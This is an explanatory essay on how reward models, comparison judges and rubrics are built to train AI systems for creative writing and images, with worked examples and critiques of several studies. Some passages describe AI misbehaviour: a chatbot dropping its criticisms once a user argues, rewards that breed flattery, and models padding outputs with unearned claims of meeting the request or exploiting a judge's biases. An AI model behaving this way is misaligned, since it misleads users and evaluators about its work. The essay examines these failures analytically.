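Developers train similar scorers for images. ImageReward was trained on many human judgements of how well pictures matched their descriptions and how realistic they looked. VisionReward, which also covers video, predicts preferences by answering questions about the content. A picture can match its description and still be dull, so *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) scores creativity instead, with separate scores for an object's shape, material and texture as well as an overall one. A chair made of jelly can therefore score highly for material even if its shape is ordinary.

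Five people with design training compared pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. The table shows how closely two designers' rankings correlated with each other, and how closely CREward's ranking correlated with the designers' combined ranking.

| Creativity of | Two designers | CREward and the combined ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.76 |
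| Overall | 0.65 | 0.61 |

CREward's apparent advantage over a designer in judging texture comes from columns that aren't comparable. CREward is compared with a combined ranking, which, like an average rating, contains less private taste and error than the single rankings used for the designers. A fair test would also compare each designer with the combined ranking of the other four. Han and colleagues trained CREward on the choices of Google's Gemma 3 rather than the designers', after checking that the two roughly matched, so it may also have picked up Gemma's quirks.

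CREward scores aspects of creativity separately, so a developer can see why a picture did well, which a single score wouldn't show. But it doesn't separate the scores by person, so a picture still gets one texture score when two designers disagree about its texture.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each output. In one version, the reward model predicts an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the chance that A beats B is

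$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. Two endings might both average 5, one because everyone finds it acceptable and the other because half the readers love it and half can't stand it. An ordinary reward model would score them the same, but this one could give the second a larger spread.

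The researchers tested the method on a set of chatbot conversations. In half of them, people had chosen the more helpful reply, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the model's training data didn't include those labels. When the model was trained on only one half, differences between the replies explained 89 or 77 per cent of the variation in its scores, depending on the half. When it was trained on both, they explained only 53 per cent, a sign that people had applied different standards.

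A developer can then avoid divisive outputs by scoring each one near the bottom of its predicted range. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 per cent of the time and was almost as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful replies.

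Caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but in fiction it would favour endings that nobody minds. A magazine that wants stories some readers will love could instead use a score near the top of the range. Either way, the predicted spread is partly a guess. The five readers' choices between A and B fit both strong and mild dislike, so the model's estimate of how strong the dislike is depends on the shape assumed for the distribution.

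### Rewards for groups and for one person

If developers record who made each choice, they can do more than estimate the spread. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing two choices came from the same person helps, even if that person is anonymous.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models many readers separately, estimating how much weight each gives to various features of a text. It then sorts the readers into two groups by these weights alone. One group was mostly general readers and the other mostly critics and experts, with literature students split between them. A developer could train a separate reward for each group instead of averaging their preferences. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes seeking outputs that can't be improved for one group without making them worse for another. Both endings could pass that test, the plain one because readers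 like Ruth prefer it and the ornate one because readers like Dev do.

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the tastes of individual researchers rather than a group. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 machine-written research ideas from −2 to 2. Three language models, which the paper also calls researchers, scored the same ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a reward model for each of the five, then used it to train a small language model to propose ideas.

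A fixed rewriting model first restated every new proposal in neutral words, removing sales talk and unjustified certainty. The reward model scored this version, so a proposal couldn't earn points just by sounding exciting. A separate judge then deducted points if the original proposal misrepresented earlier work, repeated it, was impractical or incoherent, or would matter little even if it succeeded. Proposals also lost points for being too long or incorrectly formatted.

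For both PhD researchers, the reward model trained on their own ratings predicted their preferences best. On ideas for new requests, the first researcher's own model put 76.6 per cent of that researcher's pairs in the right order, compared with 74.7 per cent for the other researcher's model. For the second researcher's pairs, the figures were 80.0 per cent for their own model and 74.6 per cent for the other. Most of what each model had learned therefore helped predict the other person's preferences too. Reward models trained on the language models' scores ordered only 46 to 67 per cent of the two researchers' pairs correctly.

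When the two researchers compared their personal systems' ideas with GPT-4.1's, one preferred the personal system in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Thirty coin tosses would produce 19 or more heads about one time in ten. Neither researcher compared their own system with the other's, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer ideas tailored to them. The language models did make that comparison, and each one's totals always favored its own system.

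### Does a personal reward flatter?

A system trained on Dev's ratings to write for Dev may learn to tell him what he likes to hear. TIGER's neutral rewriting addresses one form of flattery, in which attractive wording makes a weak idea look strong. It can't stop a system from learning that a researcher enjoys ideas that confirm his own theory, because rewriting keeps those ideas.

The deductions for poor quality are a better protection, and they seem to have mattered most. One of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the full system with versions that each lacked one part. It chose the full system in 69 of 76 pairs when the quality judge was missing, in 51 without the personal reward, and in 45 without the rewriting. No person judged these versions, so we don't know whether the deductions also reduced flattery as people experience it.

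A shared reward can also encourage flattery, by favouring whatever most people like to hear. How much any reward encourages flattery depends partly on what the developer asks readers. Ines's personal reward would favour the ornate ending if the developer asked which she would rather reread, and the plain one if the developer asked which is better written. A developer can also limit how much taste affects the score. An ending that overlooks the nailed-up letterbox should lose points whatever the reader's taste, even if they would never notice the mistake.

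### Can a system that pleases everyone have taste?

An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that taste consists mainly in rejecting things. A person with good taste finds most work intolerable and won't change her mind to please others. Chatbots, which have to please everyone, praise autumn to one user and spring to another. When the author showed the essay to a chatbot, it found five flaws, then withdrew all five when he argued back.

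The theory behind reward models partly supports him. A score that rewards winning against many alternatives can favour work that most people find acceptable over work that some people love. But the essay blames the companies' need for customers, and concedes that AI isn't inherently incapable of taste. One reader replied that the author had in effect explained how to give AI taste, by letting it be opinionated. A reward model trained only on Ruth's choices would give the ornate ending a lower score whoever asked, and Dev's objections wouldn't change that score, because the model's only input is the ending.

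Firmness isn't enough for good taste either, since a program that subtracts a point for every word will always give a text the same score. The essay's examples show how far firm judges can differ. Virginia Woolf called *Ulysses* "illiterate", while Vladimir Nabokov thought it the greatest masterpiece of twentieth-century prose. A reward trained on both verdicts would have to average them or leave one out.

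The essay is most convincing about what we can learn from rejection. When a reader chooses between two endings, the record is the same whether she loved her choice, slightly preferred it or disliked both. A developer who wants a model to learn what a reader can't stand has to ask for that separately, for example with a "neither is any good" button.

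## Can a model be trained by having its work compared?

Dev might give the ornate ending a 7 one day and a 5 the next, because he has no fixed idea of what a 7 means. If he reads the two endings side by side, he only has to say which is better. He judges both in the same mood, and it doesn't matter whether he marks harshly or generously.

A comparison records which work someone prefers but not by how much, so comparing is better than scoring only if people make smaller errors when they compare. They often did in the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), and comparisons gave more accurate estimates when the errors in them were small enough. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) calculates how much smaller the errors need to be when both methods use the same number of judgements.

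The reward models in the previous section also learned from comparisons, but they turned those comparisons into Bradley–Terry scores and then scored each new output on its own. A developer can instead have a language-model judge compare new drafts from the model being trained. The judge doesn't need to write well itself. *Rubric Curriculum RL* relies on the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good output is easier than producing one.

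### Scoring against the group's average

Many of these systems use a training algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. It deals with the problem that a score means little by itself. A 6 may be excellent for a hard request and poor for an easy one. Earlier methods trained a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict what score to expect. GRPO has the policy produce several outputs for the same request and uses their average score instead. Each output then gets an advantage:

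$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose a judge scores five endings 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. Training makes endings with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. It also limits how far the probabilities move in one step and penalises the policy for drifting too far from where it started.

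GRPO turns even ordinary scores into comparisons, so a judge who gave every ending two points less would produce the same advantages. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others for the same request. Developers therefore often sample more outputs per request than they did with older methods. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64. If all the outputs get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

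One failed output can distort the advantages of the whole group. Suppose four paintings score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. The best painting's advantage is 2.7 higher than the worst's. Now add a fifth painting that scores 0 because its program didn't run. The standard deviation becomes much larger, and dividing by it shrinks the difference between the same two paintings to 0.2, so the model learns much less about which of the four was better. Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) describes this problem, which the project solved by no longer dividing by the standard deviation.

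### A temporary opponent

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used comparisons to train a model to write, mainly in Chinese. They first built a judge from Qwen3 32B, a language model from Alibaba. The judge receives a request and two responses. It starts from a few general principles, such as following instructions, and adds others suited to the request. It then critiques both responses and scores each from 0 to 10, and the response with the higher score wins.

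To teach the judge this routine, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write critiques for 1,000 pairs of responses whose preferred response was already known. They showed Claude each pair in both orders, and it favoured whichever response came first about 60 per cent of the time. They kept the 500 pairs on which Claude chose correctly in both orders and trained the judge to imitate its critiques of them.

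They then trained the judge further by reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for scoring the preferred response higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with a smaller reward if the preferred response's score was less than two points higher. Jia and colleagues say their method turns subjective assessments into verifiable rewards. A program can verify that the judge agrees with a recorded preference, but that agreement doesn't show that the preferred response was better.

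Once the judge was ready, the researchers used it to train the policy, the model that does the writing. For each request, the policy writes a group of drafts, and the training program picks one at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares every draft with it. A draft that beats the reference gets 1, and any other draft gets −1. The training program uses these numbers directly as the advantages.

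Suppose the model writes five endings, which the judge would rank A, B, C, D, E from best to worst. The table shows what happens for each possible reference.

| Reference | A | B | C | D | E | Total | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −5 | No |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | Yes |
| C | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |
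| E | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 | Yes |

The reference gets −1 because it can't beat itself. When A is the reference, every draft gets −1, so the scores don't show which drafts are better. The researchers therefore discard a request if the sum of its scores, ignoring sign, is more than 0.6 times the number of drafts, or 3 in this example. Averaged over the other four references, A scores 1, B 0.5, C 0, D −0.5 and E −1. Each reference only separates the drafts that beat it from the rest, but the averages follow the judge's full ranking.

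This method, which compares one draft with each of the others, also needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair. Five drafts take four comparisons instead of ten, and 16 drafts take 15 instead of 120.

Jia and colleagues considered using a good draft from an earlier round as the reference, but the model improved so quickly that old drafts became too easy to beat. A reference from the current group improves along with the model.

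### What the Writing-Zero tests found

The researchers trained two writing models this way. Writing-Zero started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text. Writing-R1 started from a model they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions and reason before answering. For comparison, they also trained both starting models with GRPO and an ordinary reward model that scored each response separately.

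| Model | WritingBench, a public test | The researchers' own test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model, trained on scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned model, trained on scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The model trained on comparisons did better on the researchers' own test, but the one trained on scores did better on the public test, with 8.87. Jia and colleagues discount that result because some of the score-trained model's responses had degenerated into gibberish, which the public test apparently failed to penalise. Their own test isn't independent, though, because it uses another reward model that they trained on in-house data, and whose results they say agree well with people's judgments.

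People also compared responses to 166 requests. They preferred Writing-R1 47 times and its fine-tuned starting model 13 times, with 106 ties. When Writing-R1 was compared with the fine-tuned model trained on scores, it won 28 times and lost 18, with 120 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 nearly one time in five. The evidence that training helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence that comparisons worked better than scores.

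The clearest difference was in length. Models trained on scores often add a long explanation of how well their response meets the request, whether or not it does. On a set of creative requests, the base model trained on scores wrote responses with an average length of 1,872, of which 417 was explanation. Writing-Zero's responses averaged 1,292, of which 58 was explanation. The shorter explanations account for about three fifths of the difference in total length.

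Comparison doesn't remove this problem by itself, since a judge could always prefer the longer draft. In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to write a farewell card to a cat that has lived with its owner for fifteen years. The fine-tuned model trained on scores wrote four cards and explained their design in four points, while Writing-R1 wrote one card and explained it in five.

The experiment also changed both the judge and the training algorithm, so we can't tell which reduced the explanations. The judge picked the preferred response in only 57.5 per cent of the researchers' creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7 per cent for the reward model that scored responses separately. Even so, models trained with the judge did better on the researchers' own test. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward.

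### A judge trained to give reasons

Li, Lei and colleagues trained a more accurate judge as part of RLCS, a storytelling system described in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026). The judge reads the characters' profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next part and two possible continuations. It discusses qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement before choosing a continuation.

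Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations but recorded only their choices, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate the reasons. They showed it each pair in both orders and kept about 1,400 examples in which it agreed with the screenwriters both times. They trained their judge on these examples, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on other pairs where several language models had agreed. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct choices were given more weight, to focus training on the pairs the judge had not yet learned to judge reliably.

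The largest version agreed with screenwriters on 68.3 per cent of 500 test pairs, compared with 62 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1 per cent for a reward model that scored stories without giving reasons.

These results don't show that the judge's reasons are right. Nobody compared them with the screenwriters' own reasons, and training rewarded only the final choice. The judge could praise an ending's restraint when the screenwriter had preferred its dialogue. The results also don't show that giving reasons makes a judge more accurate, because the judge saw both stories together, while the other reward model scored them one at a time. In the Writing-Zero tests, the reward model that gave no reasons was more accurate, though it had learned from about twenty times as many pairs. Testing whether giving reasons helps would require a judge that compares the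 same pairs without explaining its choices.

Li and colleagues then used the judge to train a story-writing model. As in Writing-Zero, a random draft from the group served as the opponent, but here it received 0 instead of −1. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained model's stories 59.1 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.4 per cent, with the rest ties. They also preferred the trained model's stories 62.7 per cent of the time when compared with those of a version trained in the same way but with the reward model that scored stories separately. This is fairly good evidence that the judge helped, although the reward model was easy to improve on because it agreed with screenwriters on only 54 per cent of pairs.

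### Wrong almost a third of the time

A judge that disagrees with screenwriters on almost a third of pairs can still be useful in training. Suppose its errors are random, and screenwriters would prefer a certain draft to the reference. The draft earns 1 with a probability of 0.683 and −1 with a probability of 0.317, so its average reward is

$$0.683 - 0.317 \approx 0.37$$

A perfect judge would give it 1. This judge's signal is much weaker but still points in the right direction, and training averages over many comparisons. If the judge's errors were independent, the majority of 25 verdicts on the same pair would be right about 97 per cent of the time.

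Real judges tend to repeat their errors, so more votes from the same judge help only a little. When Jia and colleagues took eight votes from their judge on each creative-writing pair, its accuracy rose only from 57.5 to 59.2 per cent. If its errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen to about 66 per cent.

A model can also learn to exploit errors that a judge repeats, instead of improving its writing. Suppose a judge assesses most endings well but always prefers the one with more similes. It might still agree with screenwriters on 68 per cent of pairs, but training would reward the model for every extra simile.

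The error rate may also be higher in training than in the test. Li and colleagues built the test pairs to differ in dialogue, pacing or coherence. Training compares drafts by the same model for the same request, which are probably more alike and so harder to rank.

But some of the 32 per cent may be differences in taste rather than errors. In the earlier worked example, where shared and private taste were equally strong, two readers chose the same ending only two times in three. Li and colleagues don't report how often two screenwriters agreed. If they agreed on 70 per cent of pairs, the judge would predict a screenwriter's choice almost as well as another screenwriter would, but if they agreed on 90 per cent, it would do much worse.

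### Painting with code

*Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes a project that compared a model's work with pieces a person had selected. Surya Narreddi, a designer in Brooklyn, and his friend Cameron Franz trained the language model to paint flowers by writing programs, which a person can then edit directly instead of writing another prompt.

The model receives a request such as "a peach hibiscus in watercolour" and writes a program using p5.brush, a library that imitates paint. Another program runs the code and saves the image. A separate judge model compares the image with two paintings chosen at random from a reference pool, and GRPO updates the model that wrote the program.

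Narreddi and Franz first tried adding up nine signals, including several judges' marks from 0 to 10, but the marks bunched near zero. Five of the signals, including those for aesthetics and technique, correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they were mostly measuring the same thing. The reward stopped rising at about 0.65, and the model kept painting the same flat flower with five rounded petals.

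Narreddi then rated 1,664 generated images one at a time as "love", "okay" or "nope". The 117 he loved became the starting point for the pool. The new reward was

$$R = 0.05c + 0.05l + 0.30h + 0.60w$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the program runs and uses the library, and $l$ is 1 if its length is acceptable. The score $h$ comes from HPSv3, a reward model trained on many people's choices between images, and $w$ is the share of comparisons the painting wins. A painting that passes both checks, has half the maximum HPSv3 score and beats one of its two opponents receives a reward of 0.55.

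With the new reward, the model reached 0.65 three times faster and continued to improve, but the speedup means little because 0.65 doesn't measure the same thing under the two rewards. The drop in program length, from 13,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to under 2,000, is more informative. Narreddi and Franz changed several parts of the reward at once, so the improvement can't all be credited to the comparisons.

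### Whose taste is in the pool?

The pool makes Narreddi's taste the standard, because a painting earns most of its reward by beating pictures he chose. If he had preferred precise botanical drawings, a loose watercolour would have had to compete with those. Hugging Face made an open reproduction of the project with its own pool of 178 hand-rated paintings, and even describes the pool as the reward function.

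This is too strong, because the judge still decides which draft wins. Suppose Ruth fills a pool with plain endings, but the judge likes ornate prose. An ornate draft would beat every ending in her pool and earn the full reward. Her pool would set how good a draft had to be, but the judge would decide what counted as good. The pool passes on Ruth's taste only if the judge shares it or treats her choices as examples of what to look for. The judge in the reproduction also received a written description that mentioned soft edges and translucent washes, so the developer's taste entered through the instructions too.

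The reproduction included three training runs with different weights for the comparisons and HPSv3. In the two runs that used comparisons, the share of the canvas covered in paint roughly doubled, from 0.11 to 0.23 and from 0.13 to 0.30. It barely changed in the run without them. The comparisons therefore affected the style, but all three runs used the same pool, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the pool rather than the judge. Training one model against Ruth's pool and another against Dev's, with the same judge and instructions, would show this.

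One person rated the reproduction's pool and later picked the run that weighted comparisons most heavily as the most artistically interesting. This suggests the method can satisfy the person whose taste it uses, but it is weak evidence that anyone else would agree. The choice also wasn't made blind.

### Better than what?

Whether a painting wins depends on its opponent. In the reproduction, the average reward fell by half a point between two consecutive steps, although the paintings looked about equally good, mainly because they were compared with stronger opponents. This does little harm to training, because GRPO compares paintings that faced the same opponents, but it makes the reward curve misleading. The judge may add to the problem. According to Hugging Face's *watercolour grpo hps led*, the notes published with one of the trained models, the judge's verdicts were the noisiest part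 of the reward, and nobody had tested whether it would score the same image consistently.

When a model's drafts are compared only with each other, the reward can't show whether the model is improving, because five terrible endings would produce the same wins and losses as five excellent ones. Jia and colleagues therefore needed a separate reward model to track their writing model's progress.

A model could even win every comparison with its previous work without getting better. Suppose a judge prefers ending A to B, B to C, and C to A, as the majority did in the earlier example. A model that moves from C to B, then to A, then back to C wins all three comparisons but ends where it began.

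A fixed pool gives a steadier standard, but it stops being useful once the model's paintings beat everything in it. Every painting then gets full marks for comparisons, however much the paintings differ, and the developer has to find better pictures for the pool. The pools in both painting projects contained only pictures made by models.

Li and colleagues' human comparisons don't rely on the judge that trained the writer, but their results still depend on how good the opponent is. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories were mediocre, a writer could beat them most of the time and still be mediocre. The researchers could have had editors compare the writer's stories with published ones and with ones a magazine had rejected, without telling them which was which, and asked whether they would publish any of the stories.

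## Can criteria, references and partial checks supply the reward?

A judge who compares two whole endings has to weigh everything about them at once, but some parts of the job are easier. Anyone can count the words in an ending, and most readers can say whether it explains what happened to the key. Developers therefore try to split an open-ended task into parts, check the easy ones separately and leave as little as possible to taste.

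### A haiku with three criteria

A rubric reward gives an output a score $s_i$ on each criterion $i$, here from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much a criterion counts. Suppose the task is to write a haiku about winter, and the rubric requires lines of five, seven and five syllables, a word that shows the season, and surprise. A program can count syllables with a pronouncing dictionary and search the poem for season words from a list, but a judge has to assess surprise.

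The model writes two poems. The first is "The snow is falling. / Snow is falling on the ground. / The ground is now white." The second is "First snow. / My dead father's boots / still point at the door." Its first line is three syllables short.

| Criterion | First poem | Second poem |
|---|---|---|
| Syllables | 1 | 0 |
| Season word | 1 | 1 |
| Surprise | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward with equal weights | 0.70 | 0.63 |
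| Reward if surprise counts double | 0.55 | 0.70 |

With equal weights, the dull poem scores higher. The second poem scores higher only if surprise counts for more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other criteria, and the request includes no guidance on whether it should.

The weights matter most early in training. If the algorithm scores each draft against its group's average, a criterion that every draft meets makes no difference. Once the model always gets the syllables and the season right, only surprise can separate its drafts. But the early rewards favoured poems like the first, so by then the model may have almost stopped writing poems like the second.

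Better weights can't make up for a quality that the rubric leaves out. "Snow falls on the moon. / A lawyer eats my trousers. / The snow is a bus" meets the first two criteria and is certainly surprising, so it would count as a good poem under a rubric that checks only those three features.

### Fixed rubrics and growing ones

Gunjal and colleagues' Rubrics as Rewards (2025) was among the first systems of this kind. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a judge model reads the request, the output and the whole rubric, then returns one number between 0 and 1. The judge, which is often larger than the policy, weighs the criteria itself, so the developer can't see how much each one counted. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither this method nor a similar checklist method by Viswanathan and colleagues relies on a fixed check.

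*Rubric Curriculum RL* trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write short fiction, using a fixed rubric for the reward. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the untrained model's stories fluctuated and levelled off within a few hundred steps.

Their alternative adds a new criterion every 100 training steps. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of drafts on each criterion separately, and a draft's score on a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. If surprise were the third criterion for the haiku, it would count twice as much as each of the other two, and the second poem would win. Adding a fourth would cut the weight of surprise to a sixth. The researchers argue that a changing reward is harder to exploit, though the reward stops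 changing once the last criterion has been added.

The method depends on the model judging writing better than it writes. To test this, the researchers had it write several stories for a prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, rated the chosen stories above single drafts more than half the time, even when the choice was between only two stories. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

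GPT-5.2 chose stories from the model trained with the growing rubric over the untrained model's 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for the model trained with the fixed rubric. On another writing benchmark, the two trained models scored almost the same, 80.9 with the growing rubric and 80.3 with the fixed one, while the untrained model scored 77.0. People preferred the growing-rubric model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5 per cent of the time. That is good evidence that training improved the stories, but a comparison with the untrained model can't show how much the growing rubric contributed. Training with the growing rubric also improved answers to health questions, and did so more than training with a rubric written for each question.

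All of this training depends on the starting model's own judgment of each story on each criterion. The method assumes that those judgments are sound and that the criteria cover what readers care about.

### Where the criteria come from

A single list of criteria can't suit every request, since an elegy and a limerick need different things. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that writes criteria for each request before it judges the responses, and they report that its judgements agree closely with experts'. With this method, nobody has to write thousands of rubrics. But if the model hasn't learned what makes an elegy good, it will write poor criteria and judge the responses by them.

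*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about where criteria come from. Its system first expands a vague request into a fuller one, then extracts the requirements, groups them, splits them into items that can fail independently, and removes duplicates because they would change the weights. For example, a haiku rubric with separate items for the 5–7–5 pattern and seventeen syllables would count the same feature twice.

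The model being trained also sees the expanded request, so the system can't mark it down for missing something nobody mentioned. The person who wanted a winter haiku never asked for surprise, so under this rule the developer would have to add it to the request or drop it from the rubric.

However carefully somebody writes the rubric, it can't reward what falls into the articulability gap.

### Requirements that quality can't buy off

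In a weighted average, a high score for surprise can offset a poem's wrong syllable count. That is reasonable if the form is a preference, but not if the poem is for a competition that requires 5–7–5. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a reward for strict requirements like this in *RLMR*.

One model, trained on 200,000 human choices between pairs of texts, scores the quality of each draft. Another draws up a checklist from the request and marks each item. A draft that fails any item loses $\delta$ points, and the system makes $\delta$ just large enough to push every failing draft below the group's average:

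$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of drafts, $k$ the number that fail, $r_i$ their quality scores, $r_{\max}$ the highest score among the failing drafts, and $\gamma$ how far below the new average that draft must end up.

Suppose the quality scores are 9 for the poem about the boots, 5 for the dull one and 7 for a third haiku with the right number of syllables. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the penalty is (27 + 1.5 − 21)/2, or 3.75. The boots poem drops to 5.25 and the average to 5.75, so only the third haiku is above average and becomes more probable. The dull poem also has the right number of syllables, but that alone earns it no credit, and it still ranks below the boots poem. If the group had contained only those two, the penalty would have been 5 and the dull poem would have scored higher, 5 to 4. When every draft fails, the formula divides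 by zero, and the system discards the group.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5 32B. WritingBench measures writing quality, ComplexBench tests combinations of instructions, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as word counts.

| Reward used in training | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.42% | 80.41% |
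| Requirements only | 5.73 | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Rewarding only quality made the model worse at following instructions, and rewarding only the requirements made it a worse writer. RLMR improved both instruction following and writing. However, the full system also discards groups in which all the drafts score very high or very low. Without this filter, it scored 7.34 on WritingBench, so the penalty alone accounts for only about a quarter of the lead over simple averaging.

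The abstract also reports a 72.75 per cent win rate with expert raters, which appears nowhere else in the paper. In the main text, Liao and colleagues report that RLMR won 45.5 per cent of comparisons with the quality-only model and 33.5 per cent with the averaging model, counting ties separately. The 33.5 per cent may be a clear lead or a narrow one, depending on how many of the other comparisons were ties. These comparisons were of overall performance, which the preprint, *RLMR* (2025), defines as how useful a response was and how much editing it needed. A useful advertising slogan would do well on that measure even if it had no literary merit.

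RLMR therefore checks requirements and leaves literary quality to an ordinary reward model, which has the problems of fitting one score to many people's choices. It also treats meeting most of the requirements as no better than meeting none. That may be right for a form with a strict word limit, but a haiku with one extra syllable is not a complete failure.

### Matching a reference

Another way to reward writing is to compare it with a good example. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had a language model list the key points of a reference answer and pick short keywords for each point. In training, a program finds those keywords in the model's draft and measures the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order in both texts. It divides the length of that sequence by the number of keywords in whichever text has more:

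$$\text{match} = \frac{\text{longest shared sequence}}{\text{longer keyword list}}$$

Suppose the plain ending is the reference. Its one key point is how the woman leaves, and its keywords are "locked", "key", "letterbox" and "bus". The ornate ending contains only "key", so it scores 1/4, while the string "locked key letterbox bus" scores 1.

Small programs, also written by a language model, then check style, such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the content and style scores. The string would lose style points for being too short, but a longer piece of nonsense with the four words in the right order might not. The method uses three references for each request and counts the best match, which helps. If both endings were references, the ornate one would get full marks for content too. A good ending unlike any of the references would still score badly.

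On five tests of general chat and instruction following, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 31.1, compared with 28.8 for an ordinary reward model and 28.3 for a rubric judge. The method beat fine-tuning on ten times as many examples by only 0.6 points for this model and 1.3 for one with 7 billion parameters, though Jiang and colleagues call the improvement substantial. The method also saves compute because no reward model has to run during training.

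These tests suit the method. A good answer about how to appeal against a parking fine has to mention the deadline and the evidence, so checking for the right keywords comes close to checking for the right content. But two good story endings may share almost no words. Rewarding a draft for how closely it resembles the references assumes that the references are good and that other good answers resemble them. In this experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, and trained readers had a low opinion of the prose of the larger GPT-4o.

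### Choosing an ending instead of writing one

Zhang and colleagues do most of their training on records of people's choices between two responses, which avoids scoring new writing. The model sees a request and both responses, reasons about which is better, and answers A or B. A program gives it a reward of 1 if its answer matches the recorded choice and 0 otherwise.

As in *Writing-Zero*, the program can verify only a match with somebody's recorded preference. The model also gets no reward for writing anything. When the researchers trained a model only on these questions, its responses shrank and stayed short. They therefore added a reward model, with a weight of 0.1, that scored the model's own responses to a small set of ordinary requests.

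The combination worked well for models already trained to reason. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 40.76 across seven benchmarks, compared with 37.47 when trained with only the reward model. Nearly half of the gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, but the score on a creative-writing test also rose, from 69.52 to 75.65. When both methods used the same set of requests, the average gain was 1.75 points. A model without reasoning training gained only 0.50.

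Learning to judge might help a model notice weaknesses while it plans its own response. The researchers tested whether the extra preference data alone explained the gain by training a model directly to make the preferred responses more probable and the rejected ones less so. That model averaged only 33.77, but it had no reward model scoring its own writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

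This method is also in some tension with the growing rubric, which works because a model can recognise better stories than it usually writes. Given that gap, training a model to judge may not improve its writing to the same degree. The method checks the model's choice and assumes that the skill carries over to writing, but only tests of the model's own writing can confirm this.

### Can a reward do without judges?

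Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, try to replace judges with probabilities. Their starting point is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the text's $t$-th token and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

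Computing perplexity requires no judgement, but by itself it measures only how predictable a text is. A model would probably find "The snow is falling" more predictable than the boots that point at the door, so rewarding low perplexity would favour the dull poem. Rewarding high perplexity would favour gibberish.

OPERA's training reward uses a reference response instead. The model reasons, writes a draft, and computes how probable the reference is given both. Part of the reward is the share of other drafts in the group that make the reference less probable than this draft does. The other part counts the reasoning steps that contain a phrase such as "wait" or "but" and make the reference more probable. One such step adds 0.46 and three add 0.91 in total, so further ones make little difference. The researchers give the reasoning steps 70 per cent of the weight and the comparison between drafts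 30 per cent.

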